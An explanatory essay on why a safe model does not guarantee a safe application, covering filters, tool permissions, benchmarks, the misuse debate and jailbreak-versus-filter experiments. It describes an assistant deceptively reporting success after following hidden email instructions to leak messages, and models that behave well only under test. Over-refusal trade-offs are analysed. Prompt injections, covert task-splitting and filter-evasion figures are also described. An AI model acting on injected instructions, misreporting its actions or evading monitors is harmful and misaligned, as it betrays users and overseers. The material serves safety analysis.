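# Why a safe model does not guarantee a safe AI application

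## From a model to a finished application

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a step called safety training. Most people use a model only through an application, such as a chatbot or a program that answers email, which combines the model with standing instructions, filters, databases and links to other software.

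Most published safety tests score the model, but the public uses the application, which can be safer or more dangerous than the model inside it. Here, "underlying model" means the trained model inside an application, after safety training and before anything is added around it. A "safeguard" is any measure outside the model's weights that limits harm. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes in a deployed system the weights, prompts, document search, stored memories, tool connections, monitoring and human operators.

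Control over the application is divided among the model developer, which trains the weights; a hosting company, which runs them on its computers; and the application builder, which chooses the other parts. One company can hold more than one of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and also builds claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. If a developer publishes weights for download, the builder can host the model itself, and the developer then has little technical control over what the builder does with it.

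### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a mail assistant that uses a model the firm rents from a developer through a cloud company. An accountant at one of the firm's customers types, "Go through this morning's supplier emails and answer the ones about late payments."

The request first goes through account checks. The software firm decides who may log in and which mailbox each login opens. The developer also checks the account it can see, which is normally the firm's rather than the accountant's. These checks can change how the model responds as well as control access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from them. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same weights and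 get different answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model, so the safeguard is partly in the weights and partly in the account system.

The application then puts its system prompt in front of the accountant's words. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions written by the software firm, such as "you are a mail assistant for a finance department; never discuss salaries". A firm that rents a model through the developer's API, the interface through which one program calls another, can also leave it out. A model obeys its system prompt only to the extent that training taught it to. The text is also not reliably secret, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise builders to assume that outsiders can recover it and to keep passwords and private data out of it.

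The request then goes to the input filter, a classifier that can block it before the model runs. The classifier is often a small language model, called a guard model. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a design in which the guard model writes a short assessment, for instance that the text is unsafe and that the category is violence. A pattern-matching program then converts the assessment into one of three labels: safe, unsafe or controversial. The guard model's wording varies from run to run, so the fixed labels give the rest of the application a consistent input.

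Who can install a filter depends on what data the filter needs. The builder, the hosting company and the developer can all install one that reads only text. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, lists open-source packages for this, including NeMo Guardrails, which aims to keep a model from raising topics the builder does not want. Other filters use data from inside the model, so a firm that only rents access to the model cannot build them. For example, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GradSafe, a detector that uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a given answer more likely. OpenAI also uses internal data when it runs classifiers on Astra's activations.

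The accountant's request is harmless and passes. The application then fetches the morning's emails and adds them to the model's input. The builder decides which mailboxes the search may open, and a mistake here can do damage even if the model is safe, because a user may receive documents she has no right to see. However, anyone who can write to the accountant can control what an email contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing an assistant to send out all recent internal communications. If the model follows such text, that is a prompt injection. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input built to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent, and the instruction ("forward these messages") may be one the model would rightly carry out if the user had given it.

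If the input filter ran before the emails arrived, it cannot have caught the hidden text. An application that reads outside material needs another check when that material arrives. In many of Anthropic's products, a probe inspects whatever a tool returns and flags content that resembles an injected instruction.

The underlying model runs only at this point. Its developer controls the weights, unless the builder has trained the model further on its own data. The model can answer or refuse in text, and in an application with tools it can also produce a tool call.

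The builder gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. A tool for sending mail, for example, takes a recipient and a body. The model cannot send mail itself. To make a tool call, it writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, and the application's code carries out the call. The builder can have the code check permissions first, and is responsible for that check. A rule that mail may go only to addresses on the supplier list would stop the forwarding to a stranger, whatever the model wrote. A rule that the accountant must approve each message would give her the chance to stop it, provided she reads the message before approving it.

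Developers add their own checks at this stage. Some of Anthropic's products pair the probe on incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls. OpenAI has a monitor that follows Astra's reasoning and actions and halts a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues. Through the API, the task stops, and the mail assistant's builder would have to plan for that.

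The output filter checks the reply before the accountant sees it. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a guard model reads the prompt and the reply together. If it labels the pair unsafe, the application discards the reply and shows a fixed refusal instead ("Sorry, I cannot help with this matter"). This requires a second full run of a language model for every answer, which is too much for a device with little computing power, so an application that runs on a phone may well have no output filter.

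Finally, the builder can log which messages went out under whose login, and the developer can log the traffic that reached its model. Each may lack the other's records. OpenAI counts offline detection, which searches past traffic for signs of abuse, as one of its layers, alongside refusals and classifiers. Such a review comes too late to stop the first message from being stolen, but it can still lead to the account being closed before many more are.

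Any of these parties can change its part on any day. The served version is the exact combination of weights, instructions, filters and settings that answers users at a given moment. Strictly, a test result applies only to the version the testers used.

### The pipeline as a formula

For a plain chatbot, without documents or tools, Xin and colleagues compress the arrangement into one expression:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

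P is the prompt. The inner filter passes P on unchanged if it finds nothing wrong, and otherwise blocks it or substitutes a stock reply. LLM is the model, which turns the prompt into an answer. The outer filter treats the answer the same way the inner filter treats the prompt. An attack on the application succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the model complies, and the answer passes the outer filter. Jailbreak research has mostly tested only whether the model complies.

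The expression leaves out much of what the accountant's assistant does. The assistant works in a loop in which the model calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it writes a reply. Each result is a new input that P did not contain, and each call is an output that acts on the world before there is a reply to filter. An application with tools would need to run both filters at every step of the loop.

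### How a benchmark scores safety

A safety benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts, a judge and a score. Xin and colleagues built one such set by combining five older benchmarks and removing near-duplicates. It contains 417 harmful prompts in ten categories, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. The judge, usually another language model, receives the harmful goal and the answer, and returns 1 if the answer serves the goal and 0 if not. The score is a share of the total.

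The two most important measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result, and the false-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or a filter blocks. Suppose a tester has 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. The model alone gives harmful help on 40 of the harmful prompts and refuses 4 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 20% and its false-refusal rate is 2%. When the tester turns on the filters, the input filter blocks 34 of those 40 harmful prompts and the output filter catches 4 of the remaining 6 answers. Only 2 attacks now succeed, so the application's attack success rate is 1%. But the filters also block 16 harmless prompts that the model would have answered, which raises the number of false refusals to 20 and the rate to 10%. The attack success rate means little without the false-refusal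 rate, because a filter that blocked everything would bring the attack success rate down to 0%.

Xin and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of harmful prompts for which neither filter raises an alarm. This rate is easy to confuse with the attack success rate of the whole application, but it also counts prompts that get past the input filter but are refused by the model. The output filter has nothing to flag in a refusal, so these prompts count as passes even though they cause no harm.

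Attackers are also more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. On a benchmark of prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with fifteen. A fixed list of prompts also cannot replace testing against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the safeguards and changes the attack to get around them.

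Anthropic's tables for Opus 5 illustrate how much a score depends on the configuration. The company tested plainly harmful requests in seven languages, both on the API without a system prompt and with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. With the system prompt, the share of responses that furthered the harm was 1.46%, compared with 3.66% without it, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. Reasoning may account for some of the difference, since the model always reasoned before answering in the claude.ai runs but only in some of the API runs. Neither figure describes the finished product, because Anthropic left out the real-time probes and monitoring that it uses in production.

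Common rules for this kind of reporting are new. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, issued guidance that does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards or tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The guidance refers readers elsewhere for agent tests.

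### Two directions of the gap

An application can be safer or less safe than the model it is built on. It is safer when a safeguard stops something harmful that the model would have done. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put an input filter in front of a small model. The share of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. An application is less safe when building it weakens the effects of safety training, or when it gives the model powers that the safety test didn't cover.

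Scores based on text miss harm done through those powers. Suppose the mail assistant follows the hidden instruction, forwards a month of internal messages to a stranger, and then tells the accountant, "I have answered the three suppliers." A judge that checks this reply for harmful content finds none, because the harm was in the recipient's address inside a tool call, and the judge was given only the reply.

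Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared what models say with what they do. They gave five open-weight models harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available, and scored the tool calls against twenty fixed rules. One type of rule marks a call as unsafe if, among other things, it sends something to an outside recipient whom nobody has approved, as with the unauthorised email. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe call once it had tools, so the application is less safe than the chat score suggests.

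Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts in the tool setting name specific tools, so some of the effect may come from the wording. The lowest figure, 10% for Command R 7B, is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Conversely, an application can become safer even if its model does not. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools and planted personal data. With every model, some runs ended in a refusal after the model had already made the forbidden call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same sequence with document search. Cartagena and Teixeira then added a layer of fixed rules outside the model, which blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned.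 Leaks of personal data fell for all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. A tester who read only the refusals could not have known that the application had become safer while the model had not.

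## The argument that safety does not belong to the model alone

Cartagena and Teixeira's layer of rules made an application safer without changing the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in 2024 that most defences against misuse should work this way. In their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), they say that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety have no meaningful answer unless the context of use is specified.

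### Why a model cannot tell good users from bad

Narayanan and Kapoor do not number their premises, but the argument runs like this:

1. Whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model cannot see what the person will do with it, because someone with bad intentions can leave that out of the request.
3. The model may therefore get the same request from harmless users and from misusers, and it must either help them all or refuse them all.
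4. Refusing them all would deny help to a great many harmless users.
5. Most defences against misuse therefore have to sit outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models can use public information about a person to write her a persuasive phishing email. Such an email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and that she needs to open an attachment. A project manager might send her the same text. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model. Since the manager and the attacker can make identical requests, no training can teach the model to refuse the attacker without also refusing legitimate users like the manager.

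A developer may be able to fix the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, but the thief doesn't need a jailbreak, because even a model with perfect safety training would write the email. Likewise, a propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

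The premise most open to challenge is that the model cannot know the context. This is true when a stranger makes the request, but an application can find out who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that any line between answering and refusing will block some legitimate users and let some attackers through. It proposes checking users' identity or institutional affiliation, which are hard to fake, whereas a safety system that infers the context from the request relies on whatever the requester chose to write. OpenAI's stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts also depends on who is asking. These schemes weaken the premise but not the conclusion, because the check on the user happens outside the model.

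A model can do badly when it has only the text to go on. *The Same Zero* (2026), a paper comparing defences for AI agents, describes a defence in which the model read the agent's stored memories, guessed from the wording whether each came from the user or from outside, and authorised actions accordingly. In a permissive setting, 98.4% of attacks succeeded, while in a strict setting the defence blocked every harmless action. These were attacks on an agent's memory rather than requests from misusers, but the model had the same difficulty, because an attacker could write whatever text the model would trust.

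The choice between helping and refusing is less stark than the argument assumes, because a model can also give useful general help and leave out dangerous detail. Developers call this a safe completion. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested this with sets of prompts that vary the intent behind a request. When a model answered both the benign and the ambiguous version safely, its helpfulness score was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one. Most of the loss on ambiguous prompts came from answers that included unsafe detail. Requests for explanations and troubleshooting were among the harder ones, because a mechanism or a diagnosis can itself be the dangerous part. Safe completion does not work for a request such as writing a phishing email, because the email contains no separate dangerous detail that the model could leave out.

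Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenders should concentrate on the places where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means using email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. These defenses can check the link itself and work just as well on emails that people write. Narayanan and Kapoor also see promise in monitoring accounts. An analyst who reviews hundreds of past requests from one account has far more information than a model judging a single request, and may also have the finished attack as evidence of intent.

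They would also change the job of red teams, the testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team that checks whether a model can be misused will always find that it can. They think it would do better to give early warning of new attacks that models make possible, such as a hack that is automated from gathering information on the victim to hiding the traces. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovered such an ability and could not prevent its misuse would have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

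### What refusing everyone costs

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection, and they do not say that training models to refuse is useless. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

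The essay originally gave another exception, intimate images made without the subject's consent. A reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. Phishing emails pose the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay, but added that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff that many developers make, whereas refusing all emails is hard to justify. By their account, then, where a defence belongs depends on both what context the model lacks and how much is lost by refusing everyone.

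A rough formula makes the comparison explicit. Among requests that look alike to the model, let p be the share that come from misusers, H the harm that refusing one misuser prevents, and B the benefit that one harmless user loses through a refusal. Refusing all of them is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)B

H includes only the harm that the refusal prevents. If a misuser can get the same help from a search engine, H is small even if the harm would be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing tools.

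Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that the essay makes important points but is wrong in places, and objected to blanket rules. Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or in the setting where people use it, so each risk requires a separate judgement about where in the AI's development and use a measure will do most good. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cullen still rejects their default presumption that a defence against misuse belongs outside the model, and starts with no presumption about where it belongs.

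This makes no difference for phishing. If one in a thousand requests for a deadline reminder comes from a thief, refusing them all would fail 999 honest people to stop one thief, who could write the reminder himself. Anyone who follows Cullen's advice to look for the best place to intervene will also choose the email scanner.

Both positions also favour refusing to produce child sexual abuse material. There is no legitimate use to protect, so B is close to zero, and the model needs no further context to recognise the request. That doesn't mean the refusal must be in the weights, because an output filter can also recognise such an image without knowing who asked for it, and can still stop the image if a jailbreak defeats the model's training. But anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the filter out, which is a reason to act on the model itself.

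The default matters in dangerous biology because the harm, H, could be enormous, even though misusers are presumably very rare among people who ask about biology and refusing all help with bioengineering would withhold a great deal of useful help. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor played down the model's contribution, writing that information on how to create pathogens is readily available on the internet and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a would-be attacker might ask along the way are about ordinary synthetic biology.

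Later evidence counts against the idea that a model adds little to a search engine. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on protecting the safety training of downloadable models, cites a controlled study of novices working on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting such information despite the models' safeguards. The study does not refute what Narayanan and Kapoor say about laboratory work, because someone with accurate answers is still far from having a working pathogen.

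Another test supports their doubts about judging requests one by one. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports on work by the firm Alice, whose chemistry and biology specialists checked models' answers for accuracy and practical use. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with highly dangerous biological materials, from acquisition to deployment. Each request seemed a proportionate follow-up to the previous answer, so a refusal rule applied to single requests would have had little reason to block any of them. Here, though, the missing context was in the conversation itself, so a safeguard applied to the whole session would have had a better chance of detecting the problem.

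A developer can also limit what a model can do before anyone types a request. *Position* (2026) argues that limiting a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from aligning it with people's preferences. It distinguishes measures applied to the training data, to the weights, and to the inputs, outputs and actions of the deployed system, and recommends combining them because each fails in a different way. For example, leaving virology out of the training data makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers.

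One developer's refusals also prevent less harm if a competitor's model will answer. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, and it warns that terrorists could shop around for a model that helps them. For biology, Cullen's approach is the better guide, because a presumption against measures in the model could rule out those that stay with it in every application. But Cullen's approach still requires the developer to weigh a tiny p against an enormous H, and nobody knows either number well.

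### Accidents in which every part works

Unlike misuse, accidents can happen without anyone intending harm or breaking a rule. Engineers had a theory of accidents long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson of MIT is the best-known proponent of system safety, an approach that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. On this view, accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, so making every part reliable does not make the whole safe. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied the approach to AI.

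From the builder's point of view, the mail assistant forwarding internal messages to a stranger is an accident of this kind, although an attacker triggered it. The search fetched the right emails, the model followed an instruction in its input as it was trained to do, and the mail tool delivered the message to the address it was given. Each part could pass its own test, and a more reliable mail tool would not have prevented the leak. The system lacked a rule about whose instructions may cause mail to leave the company, and no single part was responsible for having one.

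*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how much this tradition differs from current practice with large models. Safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers on the most advanced AI models typically ask about dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as whether the model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The engineers' approach requires knowing the setting in which a system will be used, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this because other firms will build the applications.

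Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the dependence on setting into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

The behaviour of a deployed system depends on the model's weights, the scaffolding (prompts, memory, document search, interface and tools) and the context (the users, the task and the people who oversee it). Someone who tests the model alone cannot work out how the system will behave without specifying the scaffolding and context or assuming that they make no difference.

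The argument is illustrated with two imaginary systems for doctors that use the same model weights. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The second makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the weights gives both systems the same score, although the first may recommend a drug the patient is allergic to.

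An experiment in the same paper suggests that builders also can't test the model and the scaffolding separately and add up the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three leading models with four different scaffolds and had coders rate 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them. One scaffold contained instructions for the model to help users check its answers, for instance by stating its assumptions. This scaffold raised one model's rating to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's, which shows that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model inside it. The experiment measured help with checking answers rather than resistance to misuse, so it isn't direct evidence about jailbreaks.

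The formula also includes the model, M. Nobody can infer an application's behaviour from its prompts and tools alone, or from its model's weights alone. A change to the weights affects every application built on them, including those whose builders add no safeguards, whereas a change to one application's scaffolding protects only that application. These are reasons to keep testing and improving models, even for someone who fully accepts the system safety view of accidents.

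The relevant system can also be larger than any one company's product. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can combine individually safe models to do harm. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who has a weak model on his own computer and access to a strong model with safeguards. He splits a harmful task into questions that look innocent, puts them to the strong model, and has the weak model assemble the answers. The strong model never gets a harmful request, and the weak one could not have done the hard parts. To notice the attack, the strong model's provider has to look for patterns across many requests, and it cannot see the attacker's computer, where the weak model assembles the answers.

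### What a test result can prove

If the behaviour of an application depends on so many things, a bad test result is more conclusive than a good one. One successful attack proves that the tested system has a flaw, but even a hundred failed attacks do not prove that other attacks would fail.

A run of failed attacks can provide a limited statistical guarantee. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 attempts, this chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, provided that future attacks resemble those tested. FAR.AI reasons similarly in its *AI Security Leaderboard*. Where it found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, it reports a minimum cost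 for finding one and does not call the model secure.

The proviso is the weak point, because an adaptive attacker will look for attacks that do not resemble the test. *The Same Zero* gives an example from a defence for AI agents that remember earlier sessions. A fixed program compared the risk of each action with the least trustworthy memory behind it, using records of where the memories came from and whether the user had confirmed them. No attack succeeded when the records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

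A test can also miss a whole class of harm. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) examines agents in companies, where whether an action is harmful can depend on what happened before it. For instance, a $900 payment may be fine by itself but break a rule if the agent has already paid the same supplier $9,500 against a $10,000 limit. Several safeguards did well on the usual measures, which score actions one at a time, but left much of this risk in place. Giving a safeguard the full record of earlier actions did not fix this unless the safeguard also used the record to work out the current state, such as the running total. A builder who compared safeguards on the usual measures could therefore choose one that does little about the harm that matters most to the company.

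Measured error rates can matter greatly to a decision about deployment, even though *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) sets out mathematical limits on checking a model's outputs. The paper's result about infinitely many errors puts no minimum on the average error rate, and it does not establish how likely a successful attack is or how much damage it would do. Infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten, for example, but someone who picks a number at random from the first billion will almost never hit one. The paper objects only to claiming that, because a detector has succeeded in the past, it will also catch forms of deception that nobody anticipated.

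A successful attack proves a flaw only in what the tester attacked, so an attack that works on the model alone may still fail against the application.

### Harm before there is a product

All of these arguments assume that the danger begins when people use the application. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, rejects this assumption for advanced AI. A faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road, so inspectors can wait until the car is finished. But Korzekwa argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, for example by exploiting a weakness in the computers it runs on or by manipulating an employee. An application's filters and permissions can't prevent that harm because the application doesn't exist yet.

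He also doubts that a final inspection would work. One of his examples is Charles Ofria's simulation of evolving computer organisms. Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made the organisms replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs in the test environment and stop replicating there. A model that behaved well only during tests would also pass a final inspection.

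Korzekwa's case for harm during development was largely a forecast when he wrote it in February 2023. Developers have since had to deal with milder versions of the problem. OpenAI has described misaligned actions by models used within the company. It found that its models remembered instructions less well over long tasks, and trained them to remember better. It also built a monitor that can pause a session if the model seems to be getting around a limit set by the user.

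The objection shows that product safeguards are not enough. It weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position less, partly because they were writing about people who misuse models, while Korzekwa is writing about models that act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI's remedy also combined further training with a monitor outside the weights, so it was possible to intervene outside the model even before release. Korzekwa himself expects rules like those for product safety to be part of a workable policy, but he objects that they start too late.

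## Experiments that add safeguards to a model

The most direct way to learn how much an application's safeguards contribute is to test its model with and without them. An experimenter sends the same prompts in both tests and, in each, counts the harmful answers and the harmless requests that went unanswered. Since only the safeguards differ, they must account for any difference larger than the chance variation in the model's replies.

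Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested an input filter this way, and the results varied a good deal with the source of the prompts. The filter blocked 517 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a widely used list of bluntly harmful requests. It did less well on XSTest, which includes both unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording, blocking 181 of 200 unsafe prompts and 24 of 250 safe ones. A test on AdvBench alone would have made the filter look nearly perfect and would not have shown that it also blocks some safe prompts.

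### Published jailbreaks against six filters

Xin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind, first released in December 2025 and published in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026. They tested ten published jailbreak attacks on five small open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every attack on every model. They then passed the attack prompts and the models' answers through six filters: OpenAI's moderation service; Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, which anyone can download; InjecGuard, which builds on Prompt Guard; the gradient-based detector GradSafe; and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted to judge whether a text was harmful.

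The results for one model and one attack are fairly representative of the rest. When Mistral-7B had no filter, an attack called TAP succeeded on 98% of the harmful prompts. The table shows how each filter performed against the same attack. Its last two columns come from separate tests, one on the 417 harmless prompts and one that timed the filters on a different attack.

| Filter | Attack prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per sample |
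|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 71% | 34% | 28% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard | 87% | 69% | 8% | 6% | 0.028 |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 20% | 2% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 27% | 33% | 55% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 89% | reads prompts only | 11% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 95% | 1% | 14% | 7.22 |

(The paper's prose gives the times in milliseconds, but nobody gets an answer from a reasoning model over the internet in seven milliseconds.)

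Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The second conclusion is well supported. An attack that succeeds 98% of the time against the bare model but gets past Llama Guard 8% of the time is much less of a threat to a product that runs Llama Guard. But several features of the experiment limit how widely the findings apply, and they bias the results in different directions.

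The pass rate makes the filters look worse than they are, because it includes prompts that the model refused. Together with the attack success rate on the model alone, though, it sets limits on the attack success rate of the application. If a is the attack success rate on the model alone, p is the pass rate and s is the share of attempts in which a harmful answer reaches the user, then

max(0, a + p − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(a, p)

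When Mistral-7B was attacked with TAP, 98% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 28% of prompts passed OpenAI's filter, so the success rate against the model and filter together lies between 26% and 28%. The pass rate is a good substitute for the combined success rate here because the model refused almost nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, 27% of DeepInception prompts passed the same filter, but none succeeded against the model, so the true rate for that application is zero. When only some attacks succeed against a model, the limits are too wide to be of much use. For Llama-2-7B under PAIR, 25% of attacks succeeded against the model and 41% of prompts passed the filter, so the combined rate could be anything from 0 to 25%. Xin and colleagues also give detection rates for successful attacks alone, which are closer to what a developer needs, but only for Mistral-7B.

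Prompt Guard flagged nearly every attack, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts, so its results don't support the claim that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Without Prompt Guard, the claim depends mainly on o3, which caught almost every attack but took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per sample, and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. How well the fast filters work depends on the attack. When the target was Mistral-7B, OpenAI's filter let through none of the prompts from one attack and 64% of those from another, CodeChameleon.

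The 14 per cent figure comes from harmless prompts that share their topics with the harmful ones, including a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved and a Twitter thread on the most common methods of suicide. Few users ask for such things, so the figure does not show what share of ordinary requests o3 would block. But the users who do ask may be historians or nurses, and blocking their requests would barely change an average over ordinary traffic.

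The most serious limitation is that nobody adapted the attacks to the filters. The attacks' inventors designed them to defeat a model's training, and most had no reason to make the prompts hard for a second program to detect. One of the ten attacks, called Adaptive, adapts to the target model but not to the filter. It succeeded on 99% of prompts against Mistral-7B without a filter, but OpenAI's filter flagged every one of them. An attacker who knew about the filter would have dropped that attack after a few tries. Xin and colleagues observe that attacks which disguise their purpose, such as ReNeLLM, hold up better against some filters, and they acknowledge that a limited budget kept them from making large numbers of attempts.

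The target models are also old. This probably affects the detection of attack prompts least, since a filter checks the prompt regardless of which model receives it. The figures for answers depend on what the model writes, and Mistral-7B's answers are a poor guide to those of a 2026 model.

### A perfect score from models that never ran

If a safeguard blocks every prompt in a test, the test doesn't measure the safety of the model behind it. The preprint *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts in four languages, covering 335 kinds of risk drawn from laws and company policies. A judge model gave each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 1.00 because moderation on the developers' APIs blocked every prompt before the model ran. The judge scored the other twelve models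 on their own answers, and their averages ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The score of 1.00 does not measure the safety of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 as models, because either would have received it even if its training had not taught it to refuse anything. The ranking therefore places two services above twelve models, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 is not evidence that Anthropic trained the larger model better.

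Naphade and colleagues rewrote a set of prompts from 2024, partly to make them harder, and ran both sets in English to check whether the new ones were harder. On the new prompts, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2's from 0.81 to 0.62. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed at 1.00, but the test could not have detected a change in either, because moderation would have kept their scores at 1.00 however the underlying models responded.

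A developer can learn from the score that the two services returned nothing harmful for this set of prompts. But Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that they sent no harmless requests, so a service that rejected every request would have scored equally well. There is some reason to suspect heavy blocking, because the categories include academic dishonesty and advice in heavily regulated industries. In the regulated-industries category, eight of the other twelve models scored 0.11 or lower, meaning that they answered nearly all the requests. A filter that stops every prompt in such categories probably also stops many legitimate questions, though only a test with harmless prompts could show whether it does.

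The next experiment would be to run both models with moderation off. Outsiders who use a model through its developer's API usually can't do this, so the best comparisons of commercial models come from developers, who have an interest in the result.

### Classifiers for weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed comparisons published by a developer. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built filters for a single kind of danger, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

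Their method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. The chemical version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each entry. The researchers expand this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then add harmless requests and train two classifiers on the result.

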